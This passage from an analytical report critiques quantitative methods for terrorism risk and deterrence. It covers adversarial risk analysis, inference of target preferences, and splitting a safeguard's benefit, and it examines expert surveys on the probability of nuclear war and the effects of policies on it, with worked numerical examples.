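Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, while Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using them alone. The poll does little to settle the dispute. The questions covered the methods in general, because some of the seven did not know the 2006 assessment. The note also defines probabilistic risk assessment broadly enough to include decision trees, which the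 committee had recommended, so an expert could agree with both sides.

### Simulating the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis treats the attacker as someone who makes choices, as the committee did, and treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain, as the department did. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides start from the same probabilities for them. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, reject this assumption for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal their aims and beliefs.

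The analyst, who works for the defender, first lists the attacker's options. Experts then provide distributions for how much the attacker values each outcome, what an attempt would cost, and how likely the attacker thinks success is under each defence. (Some of the values can come from experts' rankings of targets.) Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of possible attackers from these distributions and finds each one's best choice against each defence. The attack probability for a given defence is the share of simulated attackers who attack.

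Each simulated attacker has fixed preferences and chooses the best option under them. The probabilities reflect only the defender's uncertainty about which simulated attacker matches the real one. An earlier method, by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, made the probability of each action proportional to its expected value for the attacker. In the three-agent example, this would give agent Z a probability of 67%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would choose the best option every time.

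*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) gives a small example in which the defender does not know what chance of success the attacker requires before attacking. The defender represents this threshold with a distribution whose mean is one third. The attacker's estimate of the chance of success could be anywhere from 50% to 100% without the defence and from 10% to 40% with it. In a million draws, 92% of the simulated attackers attacked without the defence and 43% with it.

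### A derived deterrence effect

The same method works in the earlier game between a government and an adversary. In that game, the attacker acts if *v*/*k*, the value of success divided by the cost of an attempt, exceeds 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose experts judge that *v*/*k* is lognormally distributed with a median of 3, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 1. Their 90% interval is then about 0.6 to 16. This attacker is much more determined than the one in the original game.

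The probability of an attack is

P(attack) = Φ( ln(3*p*) / σ ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. If an attack has a 50% chance of success, *v*/*k* has to exceed 2, and the formula gives an attack probability of 0.66. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success to 25% raises the threshold to 4, and the attack probability falls to 0.39. The deterrence effect is therefore 27 percentage points, although nobody asked the experts whether the safeguard would deter anyone.

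Expected damage falls by 71%, from 0.33*L* to 0.10*L*. Mitigation alone would have halved it. The experts' single distribution also applies to any other safeguard that changes only the chance of success, so the analyst would not have to reconvene the panel. For example, a safeguard that cut that chance to 10% would lower the attack probability to 11%.

The derived effect is only as good as the distribution behind it, and the width of the distribution matters a great deal.

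| Median of *v*/*k* | σ | Attack probability, *p* = 50% | Attack probability, *p* = 25% | Deterrence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 66% | 39% | 27 points |
| 3 | 0.5 | 79% | 28% | 51 points |
| 3 | 2 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 8% | 16 points |
| 10 | 1 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

The safeguard deters attackers whose *v*/*k* lies between 2 and 4. If the experts are very sure that the value is near 3, most of their probability falls in that interval and the estimated deterrent effect is large. Halving σ nearly doubles the effect. Experts as overconfident about an adversary as Friedman's officials were about world affairs could therefore greatly overestimate a safeguard's benefit. The effect is smaller for barely interested attackers, most of whom would not have attacked anyway, and for very determined ones, most of whom still attack.

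Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that deriving attack probabilities gives more precise answers than asking experts for them directly. In their simulation, the derived probabilities had a variance of about 0.00002, compared with 0.056 for the direct ones. But the direct variance is the uncertainty of an expert who knows almost nothing, while the derived variance is how much the result changed when the computer repeated the calculation with the same inputs. The variance of a simulated probability is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is now the attack probability and *n* the number of draws. For an attack probability of two thirds and their 10,000 draws, this is 0.000022, almost exactly the figure they report. More draws would reduce it further without adding any information about the attacker. The claim needs evidence that experts do better this way, which they planned to test in behavioural experiments.

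Until that evidence is available, an analyst can also ask the experts for the attack probabilities directly. If the experts in the example say that the safeguard would lower the probability only from 66% to 60%, their two sets of answers conflict. They may doubt that the attacker would notice the safeguard, or may have had something other than *v*/*k* in mind.

### Attackers who do not calculate

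The method assumes that attackers pursue their aims consistently, even if those aims are unreasonable. Some terrorists may not weigh costs and benefits, and the analyst can allow for this by mixing several types of attacker, as Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest. If the experts see a 20% chance that the group will attack whatever the odds, the attack probabilities in the example become 73% and 51%, and the deterrence effect falls only from 27 to 22 points.

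The method seems more vulnerable to a mistake about what the attacker wants than to irrationality. The example so far has assumed that a failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker. If failure instead brings publicity worth half as much as a success, the safeguard lowers the expected benefit of an attempt only from 0.75*v* to 0.625*v*. The attack probability then falls from 79% to 74%, and the deterrence effect is about 6 points, although the attacker is as rational as before. DHS had warned that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to express in a formula.

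### What the attacker believes about the defender

The success probabilities in the example are the attacker's own estimates, so experts also have to judge what the attacker knows. If the attacker has only an even chance of learning about the safeguard, the deterrence effect halves. Uncertainty about the attacker's estimate matters much less. If the attacker does learn of the safeguard, and the experts think the attacker's estimate of success is probably between 11% and 57%, with a median of 25%, this uncertainty raises the attack probability only from 39% to 40%. Experts would do better to focus on whether the attacker will find out about the safeguard. Evidence on this might come from an exercise in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win. The National Academies discuss such exercises as a way to study how the two sides would respond to each other.

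The problem gets harder when the attacker cannot see the defence and has to guess what the defender will do. That guess may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning until the defender has no more information to add. At that level they use a distribution that favours no answer, and then check whether the recommendation depends on that distribution.

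They illustrate this with a government that is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces terrorists who will analyse its decision, and a 20% chance that it faces a group whose reasoning it knows little about. Simulation gives an attack probability of 84% for the first group and 39% for the second, which gives 75% overall, and the government should use the marshals.

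Given their figures for the government's preferences and the chances of a hijacking, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds 31%. Even for the less threatening group, the probability is above that level, so the government could have badly misjudged what the terrorists thought it believed and still made the same decision.

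## Terrorists' target preferences and the benefits of deterrence

A model that derives attack probabilities needs numbers for the attacker's preferences. Few intelligence analysts know utility theory, and even someone who understands a terrorist group well may give a poor estimate of the weight it puts on casualties. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier therefore ask experts only to rank possible targets by how attractive they are to the attacker. Wang and Bier then calculate which preferences would produce those rankings.

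### From rankings to preferences

Suppose an attacker judges cities by casualties and symbolic value. City A scores 1.0 on casualties and 0.2 on symbolic value, while city B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the attacker puts a weight *w* on casualties and 1 − *w* on symbolic value, A is worth 0.2 + 0.8*w* and B is worth 0.9 − 0.4*w*. The attacker prefers A when *w* exceeds about 0.58.

An analyst who knows nothing about *w* can start by drawing thousands of values evenly between 0 and 1. About 42% of them lie above 0.58. Four experts then rank the cities, and three put A first. The analyst reweights the draws to put 75% of the probability above 0.58, counting each draw above that value 1.8 times and each draw below it 0.43 times. This raises the mean of *w* from 0.50 to 0.67.

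This technique is called probabilistic inversion. Many distributions would put 75% of the probability above 0.58, and the method picks the one closest to the starting distribution, meaning the one with the smallest value of

Σ *q* ln(*q*/*q*₀),

where *q*₀ is a draw's original probability and *q* is its new one. Draws on the same side of 0.58 keep equal weights because the rankings give no reason to tell them apart. With more cities, the distribution has to match the share of experts who put each city in each place. A computer adjusts the draws to fit one share at a time and repeats the process until they all fit.

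The result also applies to cities that nobody ranked. If city C scores 0.7 on both attributes, the attacker chooses B when *w* is below 0.5, C when it is between 0.5 and 0.625, and A when it is above 0.625. The reweighted draws give attack probabilities of 68% for A, 21% for B and 11% for C.

A ranking does not record how sure the expert is. Four experts who each thought the attacker only slightly more likely to choose A would all rank it first, and the model would then rule out every *w* below 0.58. Panel size also makes no difference, since three experts out of four have the same effect as 75 out of 100.

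Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, describes Bayesian density estimation, an alternative that can account for a small panel. It treats the analyst's starting distribution as the opinion of a chosen number of extra experts. In the example, adding four extra experts lowers the mean of *w* from 0.67 to 0.58. However, the analyst has to choose this number without guidance from the rankings.

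The alternative also uses each expert's whole ranking. It finds a distribution for each expert and averages them, as in linear pooling, whereas probabilistic inversion uses only the share of experts who put each target in each place. Wang compared two groups of three experts who ranked three targets. The groups had no rankings in common, but in both groups each target came first, second and third once. Probabilistic inversion gave one of the attributes a mean weight of 0.29 for both groups, while the alternative gave 0.25 for one and 0.32 for the other. If a panel contains two schools of thought, probabilistic inversion may merge their views into a compromise that neither school holds.

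### Ten US urban areas

Wang and Bier applied probabilistic inversion to the ten US urban areas with the highest expected damage from terrorism. In their game, a government divides a budget among the cities to minimise its expected property losses. The attacker sees the allocation and attacks the city where the chance of success multiplied by the city's value to the attacker is highest. Each extra million dollars spent on a city lowers an attack's remaining chance of success by the same proportion.

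One version of the model used each city's expected property loss and population. Another added yearly air departures and the traffic on each city's busiest bridge. Of the two hypothetical experts, Expert 1 ranked New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington as the top five, with Houston last. Expert 2's top five were Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston, with Philadelphia last.

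Both versions also included an unobserved attribute, which stands for anything the attacker cares about that the government has not thought of. Each city's score on it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the known attributes explain an expert's ranking poorly, the unobserved attribute receives more weight.

| Mean weight on the unobserved attribute | Property loss and population | With air and bridge traffic added |
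|---|---|---|
| Before any ranking, if all attributes start equal | 33% | 20% |
| Expert 1 | 31% | 24% |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 18% |

Wang and Bier report that adding the transport attributes lowered the unobserved attribute's weight for both experts. But some of that fall is automatic. Wang's dissertation starts with the same average weight on every attribute, and if the earlier study did too, the unobserved attribute's weight would fall from 33% to 20% even without the experts' rankings. Compared with these starting weights, the transport attributes helped to explain Expert 2's ranking but not Expert 1's. This fits Wang and Bier's observation that air and bridge traffic matter little in Expert 1's ranking.

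The choice of attributes also changed the budget allocation. With Expert 1's ranking and only two attributes, Washington received more money than San Francisco, although the expert ranked San Francisco higher and its expected property loss was larger ($57m against $36m). Adding the transport attributes reversed this. With Expert 2's ranking, the two-attribute model gave Houston modest funding and Philadelphia a relatively large amount. Adding the transport attributes brought the allocation closer to the expert's ranking. The better fit is weak evidence that terrorists care about bridges, because extra attributes make it easier to reproduce a ranking of six cities.

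The weights also depend on the scale used to score each attribute. Wang and Bier assumed that attackers respond to the logarithm of a quantity. Chicago's expected property loss is $115m and New York's is $413m. On this scale, if New York scores 1 and the lowest city scores 0, Chicago scores 0.69. On a linear scale it would score 0.27. Nobody asked the experts which scale attackers use.

### Attributes the defender does not know

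With an unobserved attribute in the model, every city has some chance of being attacked, however unattractive it looks and however well the government defends it. In *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility*, the government updates its beliefs about both the weights on the known attributes and the unobserved attribute after each attack. In the three-city example, an attack on B would rule out every *w* above 0.5 if casualties and symbolic value were all that mattered. If the model includes an unobserved attribute, the attack may instead mean that B has some attraction the analyst missed.

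Wang also uses the unobserved attribute to look for attributes missing from the model. In a second hypothetical exercise, with 20 cities, the experts ranked Seattle and Jersey City lower than property loss and population density could explain, and Los Angeles higher. Wang suggests that the attacker might be interested in the entertainment industry.

Other hypothetical experts put Las Vegas in the top ten, although it scored low on both known attributes. This could again point to a missing attribute, but the experts might also think that the group wants economic damage without mass deaths and so avoids crowded cities. When Wang allowed attributes to have negative weights, the results matched the second explanation, and the model relied less on the unobserved attribute. Both explanations fit the rankings, so an analyst would have to ask the experts which they meant.

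The unobserved attribute keeps some weight even when a known attribute explains a ranking perfectly, because a perfect match among a few targets could be a coincidence. Wang's simulations suggest that this weight becomes negligible with about 15 targets, more than the ten in the earlier study.

Ranking many targets is tedious, so Wang tested whether experts could rank only the most attractive ones. Ranking the top half usually gave weights within a distance of 0.3 of those from a full ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang calls this moderately reliable, but it is a loose standard. In the two-city example, a distance of 0.3 could mean *w* falling from 0.67 to 0.37, which would change the attacker's preferred city from A to B. The results were better with only two known attributes.

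### Testing stand-ins for an adversary

For a CREATE project, graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common ranked eight attack scenarios from a terrorist's point of view. Wang used probabilistic inversion to infer one student's preferences from the ranking, then compared them with the preferences obtained by asking directly about weights. The same three scenarios were least attractive under both methods, but nerve agents and airborne anthrax scored high with probabilistic inversion and much lower with direct questions. That difference is serious for a government setting biodefence priorities. Wang suggests asking the student which set of answers to trust.

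The comparison shows whether the student was consistent, but not whether the student was right about terrorists. John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for groups that resembled an adversary but would answer questions. They chose two animal-rights groups that use civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant built a model of its objectives from its publications and websites, without contacting anyone in it. A representative of the group then gave their own answers.

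For the first group, the outsider listed ten objectives and an employee listed six, covering much the same concerns. Both gave media attention the most weight, but the employee gave it 41% and the outsider 18%. The two models' scores for the four kinds of campaign they had in common had a correlation of 0.81. With only four pairs of scores, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Print advertisements and campaigns against companies scored much higher in the outsider's model than in the employee's.

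The representative of the second group used the outsider's list of campaigns, objectives and scores, and supplied only the weights and attitudes to risk. Sharing these inputs should have made agreement easier, but the correlation between the two models was 0.59 for the weights and 0.58 for the overall values of the seven campaigns. Both models ranked the campaign against Antarctic whaling first, but there was little agreement between them on the other six. The outsider gave the most weight to reducing illegal kills, while the representative gave the most to media attention.

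John and Rosoff point out that one representative may not speak for a whole group, so some of the disagreement may not be the outsiders' fault. But both outsiders misjudged how much the groups valued publicity. The groups' published material emphasised their cause, while both representatives insisted that media attention was an end in itself. John and Rosoff suspect that most politically active groups value publicity more than their publications show.

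An error of this kind could badly distort an estimate of deterrence, as the earlier example of publicity from failed attacks showed. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* inferred the aims of al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hezbollah from their leaders' statements and writings. It found a wide range of aims beyond killing and terrorising people, but a motive that leaders prefer not to mention would be hard to infer from these sources.

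Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting adversarial actions using judgment decomposition-recomposition*, follow adversarial risk analysis in splitting forecasts of an adversary's actions into separate judgements. They report reasonable performance in behavioural experiments, but terrorists have more reason than most experimental subjects to hide their preferences.

### Splitting a safeguard's benefit

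An analyst with good estimates of an attacker's preferences can still misjudge the value of a safeguard. In *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, John, Dillon and colleagues (2022) divide that value into deterrence and two kinds of mitigation. Vulnerability reduction makes attacks more likely to fail, and consequence mitigation reduces the damage from attacks that succeed. They calculate each of the three by changing one set of numbers in a decision tree and keeping the others fixed.

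Their example is deciding whether to put sniffer dogs at an airport's security checkpoints. It uses only invented figures and leaves out the cost of the dogs.

| | Without dogs | With dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bomb attack in the next year | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a firearm attack in the next year | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of stopping a bomb attack at the checkpoint | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of stopping a firearm attack at the checkpoint | 70% | 80% |
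| Expected loss from a bomb attack that is not stopped | $2,151.5m | $2,151.5m |
| Expected loss from a firearm attack that is not stopped | $801.5m | $801.5m |

Without dogs, the expected annual loss is $44.3m (0.05 × 0.3 × $2,151.5m from bombs plus 0.05 × 0.3 × $801.5m from firearms). With dogs it is $8.6m, so the dogs reduce the expected annual loss by $35.7m.

If the dogs changed only the attack probabilities, the expected loss would be $16.1m, a saving of $28.2m. If they changed only the chances of stopping an attack, the expected loss would be $18.8m, a saving of $25.5m. These two savings add up to $53.7m, about 50% more than the dogs actually save and more than the entire loss they could prevent.

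The savings from deterrence and detection overlap by $18.0m, like those of the safeguard in the first game, so adding figures from separate panels would count that amount twice. Deterrence alone accounts for another $10.2m and detection alone for $7.5m, for a total of $35.7m.

The dogs do not change the damage from an attack that gets through, so the example has no consequence mitigation. To see how all three parts overlap, suppose a safeguard halves the probability of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. Each change alone would halve the expected loss, so adding them would imply a saving of 150%. Together they reduce the loss to an eighth, a saving of 87.5%. Each part uniquely contributes 12.5 percentage points of that saving, and the remaining 50 points are shared.

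John and colleagues define the value of deterrence in two ways. Their general method compares the safeguard with and without its effect on attack probabilities. This gives $10.2m for the dogs, which is what deterrence adds when they already detect weapons. Their worked example compares deterrence alone with having no dogs. This gives $28.2m, which is what the dogs would be worth if they only deterred attackers. Either figure can be useful, but a report that doesn't say which definition it uses could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

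The simplest way to avoid double counting is to ask experts for the probabilities and let the model calculate the savings. The experts also need to know what counts as an attack. If they give the probability of a successful attack, their answer already includes the dogs' detection rate, and multiplying by that rate would count it twice.

John and colleagues note that data help least in estimating the change in attack probabilities, but a government may not always need that estimate. If the dogs did not change attackers' behaviour, they would still save $25.5m a year through detection alone, so they would be worth buying if they cost less than that per year.

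### Deterrence as a change in the attacker's expected utility

Taquechel and Lewis (2012), in *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk*, define deterrence as the proportion by which a security investment lowers an attacker's "intent", the probability that the attacker chooses a given option. They calculate intent from the attacker's expected utility for each option, measured in dollars of expected damage.

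In their example, also with invented numbers, an attacker can strike a chemical plant, a ferry terminal or both. The government improves security at the plant.

| Attacker's option | Expected utility before | Intent before | Expected utility after | Intent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | $257,000 | 12.6% | $57,000 | 3.5% |
| Ferry terminal | $764,000 | 37.4% | $764,000 | 46.5% |
| Both | $1,021,000 | 50% | $821,000 | 50% |
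| Neither | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |

Taquechel and Lewis conclude that the investment is 72% effective at deterring an attack on the plant and raises the intent to attack the terminal by 24%. Intent falls by 9.1 percentage points at the plant and rises by 9.1 points at the terminal, so the overall intent to attack is unchanged.

This result follows from the example's assumption that intent is proportional to expected utility, a rule that Rios and Rios Insua criticised in an earlier model. Doing nothing has a utility of zero, so its probability is always zero. Attacking both sites has a utility equal to the sum of the utilities of attacking each, so its probability is always 50%. An investment that leaves the attacker some chance of success therefore cannot persuade this attacker to do nothing.

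An attacker who always chose the best option would attack both sites every time. Protecting both would cut the expected utility of attacking them by 76%, to $247,000, but the attacker would still go ahead because the model assigns no cost to an attempt. The same protection would deter the attacker completely if any attempt cost $300,000, but not if it cost $200,000. Analysts can therefore infer little about deterrence from a fall in expected utility unless they also know the level at which the attacker would give up. *Target-oriented utility theory for modeling the deterrent effects of counterterrorism* (2015) treats the investment needed to deter an attack as uncertain, and warns that models without deterrence can lead a government to overspend.

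Taquechel and Lewis suggest that agencies might one day report deterrence figures to Congress. Their own example shows why these figures should not be reported alone. Protecting the plant is "72% effective" at deterring attacks there but lowers total expected loss by only 7%. Protecting the terminal is 43% effective by the same measure but lowers total expected loss by 59%. They recognise this problem and advise decision makers to look at total risk as well.

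They also defend what they call appropriate double counting, which means counting a safeguard's effect in both the probability that an attacker intends to attack and the probability that an attack succeeds. They are right as long as the model multiplies the two probabilities, since a safeguard can lower both. The error in the airport example came from adding two savings.

Taquechel and Lewis's sequel, *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* (2016), examines whether a government should publicise or hide its security spending. They found that the choice might not affect expected risk if the attacker settles on one target instead of ranking several. The policy advice can therefore depend on the rule that converts utility into intent, and neither article tests that rule against how attackers behave.

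### Attacks displaced to other targets

A safeguard can move attacks to other targets without preventing any. In the three-city example, suppose the government cuts the chance of a successful attack on city A by 20%. The probability of an attack on A falls from 68% to 28%, but the probability for C rises from 11% to 50%, and B's does not change.

In Wang and Bier's game, the attacker always attacks somewhere, so defences can affect the attacker's choice only by displacing the attack to another target. Displacement can still help. Wang proves that a government with a large enough budget can steer the attacker towards any target by defending all the others, and the government would naturally pick the target it values least. To do this, it would have to control the defences at every target, but an airport or a city usually pays for its own.

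John and colleagues list three ways attackers may respond to a safeguard: waiting, choosing another target or using a less effective weapon. In their airport example, deterrence by dogs lowers the chance of a bomb attack by four percentage points and that of a firearm attack by one, and the tree treats all five points as attacks that never happen. If the deterred bombers instead used firearms at the same airport, the dogs would save $29.3m rather than $35.7m. The benefit falls only modestly because the dogs also help to stop firearm attacks, which do less damage than bombs.

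A move to another airport would be much worse. If all the deterred attackers took the same weapons to a similar airport without dogs, they would cause an expected loss of $28.2m there, and the country would save only $7.5m. The first airport could still truthfully report a benefit of $35.7m.

The dogs would save $25.5m if attackers did not know about them and behaved as before. Deterrence therefore adds to the country's benefit only if fewer than about 36% of the deterred attackers go to the other airport. Above that share, the government would do better to hide the dogs so that they catch attackers instead of sending them elsewhere. An expert who estimates how many attackers the dogs would deter should also estimate how many of those attackers would try another airport.

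## The probability of nuclear war and the effect of policies on it

Governments act on estimates of how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail, although they have no record of failures to draw on, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe one such estimate, reported by the journalist Bob Woodward. In autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

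Three exercises were more open attempts to produce such numbers. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of security specialists in 2005. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran in 2024. Kwong and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held three workshops on how a crisis might escalate.

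| | Lugar survey | Williams and colleagues | Kwong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 specialists | 110 specialists and 41 proven forecasters | 36 specialists and forecasters |
| Event | Any attack with a nuclear explosion | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people within five years | A crisis with 25 deaths escalates, at worst to a nuclear attack on a US state |
| Period | 5 and 10 years | Until 2045 | Length of the crisis |
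| Format | 21 short questions | Two surveys, about nine hours in all | One-day workshops |
| Main result | Median 20% over ten years | Median 5% (specialists) and 1% (forecasters) | Answers up to 20 orders of magnitude apart |

### The Lugar survey

Lugar and his staff chose 132 specialists, and 85 replied. Their median probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were 16.4% and 29.2%, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of nuclear weapons, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

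*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University analysis, describes problems with a survey of these risks. The questions did not define terms such as "nuclear explosion" or "terrorist". Most participants answered nearly every question, though none could have been an expert on all of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. On the question about nuclear risk over ten years, about 13 people answered between 50% and 59%, but only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Some of the 13 probably wrote 50% to mean they had no idea. If all of them did, excluding their answers would lower the average from 29% to 25%.

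Lugar's report also put the combined risk of all four kinds of attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but gave no method. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce these figures from the averages or medians. Treating the four medians as independent risks gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's staff may have used this method and rounded up. The risks are unlikely to be independent, since a group that can obtain one such weapon has a better chance of obtaining another.

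They also criticize the specialists' ten-year estimates as too low given the five-year ones, but this seems mistaken. Two successive five-year periods with a 16.4% risk each give a 30% risk over ten years, very close to the specialists' average estimate of 29.2%.

Few readers heeded Lugar's warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and 105 used it without seriously questioning its methods. Of the 94 that quoted specific results, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. An analyst who put 29.2% into a model would have left out the specialists' disagreement, the survey's most striking result.

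### Five per cent by 2045

Williams and colleagues avoided several of these faults. They defined the event precisely and required specialists to have at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They also asked people to nominate colleagues who shared their views and colleagues who did not. The 41 proven forecasters were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in the Good Judgment Project or later contests. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and the median participant wrote about 4,200 words.

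The median specialist gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%. People with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers and the decline of arms control. People with low forecasts argued that most leaders are rational, and that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

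Williams and colleagues report medians because a few extreme answers cannot distort them, but a linear pool uses the average. A quarter of the specialists gave 18.5% or more and another quarter gave between 5% and 18.5%, so their average was at least about 6% and probably much higher.

### Annual rates

Many strategic models run in yearly steps and need an annual probability. If that probability, *h*, is the same every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

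*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, so *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A 5% chance over 20 years is therefore about 0.26% a year, and a 1% chance is 0.05%. Lugar's median of 20% over ten years is 2.2% a year, about eight times the higher of those rates. The gap does not necessarily mean that specialists became less worried between the two surveys, because Lugar's question also counted a single terrorist bomb, and 79% of his respondents thought terrorists more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack.

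A mistake in the period a probability covers also makes the annual rate wrong. Williams and colleagues write in their text that a 2015 poll gave a median of 5% over 25 years, or 0.2% a year, but their table of earlier surveys lists the same poll's result as 6.8% by 2030, or 0.45% a year.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The median specialist gave a 25% chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030, and would multiply the forecast of catastrophe by 2.3 if it did. These medians imply that 2.9 percentage points of the 5% baseline come from scenarios in which China invades. A model of the next five years needs a forecast for those years, because dividing a 20-year figure by four could give a result that is far too high or too low.

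Extending the rate beyond 2045 can also overstate the risk. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1%. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.6% over 20 years and 34% over a century. Converting the 9.6% to a single annual rate and extending it to 100 years would give 40%, which is too high because each peaceful decade makes the lower risk more likely to be the true one.

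### The effects of six policies

Williams and colleagues also asked how six policies would change the forecasts. They report each effect as a relative risk, which is the probability of catastrophe with the policy divided by the probability without it. A relative risk of 0.75 is a mitigation effect of 25%.

| Policy | Specialists' median relative risk | Superforecasters' median relative risk | Specialists' median reduction, in percentage points |
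|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reviews by all nuclear-armed states of the risk of accidental or mistaken use | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
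| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| *The six medians multiplied* | *0.35* | *0.64* | |
| All six policies together, as participants answered | 0.50 | 0.58 | 2 |

Multiplying the specialists' six medians gives a relative risk of 0.35, but they estimated 0.50 when asked about the whole package. The superforecasters' estimate for the whole package was lower than the product of their medians.

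One reason is that policies can overlap. Suppose the 5% risk consists of two percentage points from false alarms and three from deliberate escalation, and that each of two policies would remove one point by itself. Each policy then has a relative risk of 0.80, and multiplying them gives 0.64. If both policies would prevent the same false-alarm wars, their combined relative risk is still 0.80. If each independently prevents half of the false-alarm wars, it is 0.70. If one reduces the risk from false alarms and the other the risk from deliberate escalation, it is 0.60. Separate estimates for each policy are the same in all three cases, so an analyst also has to ask experts about the combined effect.

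Multiplying the median relative risks of several policies can also give the wrong figure for the whole package, even when every participant is consistent. If three experts each think that a different one of three policies would halve the risk and that the other two would do nothing, the median relative risk of every policy is 1 and the product is 1, yet all three experts expect the package to halve the risk. If each expert instead thinks that a different two of the three policies would halve the risk, the medians multiply to 0.125, while every expert expects 0.25. The mismatch in the table therefore doesn't show whether participants thought the policies overlapped or reinforced one another.

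The same problem affects a single policy. Applying the specialists' median relative risk of 0.91 for the treaty on bomb material to their median baseline of 5% gives a reduction of 0.45 percentage points. Calculating the reduction from each specialist's own answers and then taking the median gives only 0.01 points. A modeller should calculate the effect for each expert before combining the results.

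### Adopting a policy and learning that it was adopted

An arms control treaty between Russia and the United States might lower the forecast probability of nuclear war for two reasons. It could limit the weapons available, and news of it would suggest that relations had improved. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the first effect when judging policies.

News that two countries have signed a treaty can change the forecast of war much more than the treaty changes the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that relations between two nuclear powers are good, in which case the risk of war is 1%, and an 80% chance that they are bad, in which case it is 6%. The overall risk is 5%. The two countries would sign a treaty with a probability of 50% if relations were good and 5% if they were bad, and the treaty itself has no effect on the risk. Somebody who learns that they have signed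 should raise the probability of good relations from 20% to 71% and lower the forecast of war from 5% to 2.4%. But if a government somehow forced through the same treaty, the risk would still be 5%.

The study's questions about events before 2030 measured how much forecasters would change their estimates of the probability of nuclear war if they learned that an event had happened. An analyst watching for signs of danger needs this information, but choosing policies requires an estimate of the event's causal effect on that probability. The finding that the median forecast would triple if Russia and the United States fought therefore does not show how much risk a government would remove by preventing the fighting.

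When experts estimate a policy's effect for a strategic model, they should leave out only what they learn from its adoption about conditions that already existed. They should include what a rival infers from the policy, because that inference is part of its causal effect. For example, if a country gives up the option of striking first, its rival may conclude that it is less hostile and keep its own forces off alert.

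### Disagreement about escalation

Kwong and colleagues asked for conditional probabilities throughout. Their workshops covered crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, with four scenarios for each adversary. Every crisis could pass five thresholds: 100 further deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next and could add probabilities for skipping stages. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives the chance of the final outcome, which Kwong and colleagues call all-out nuclear war.

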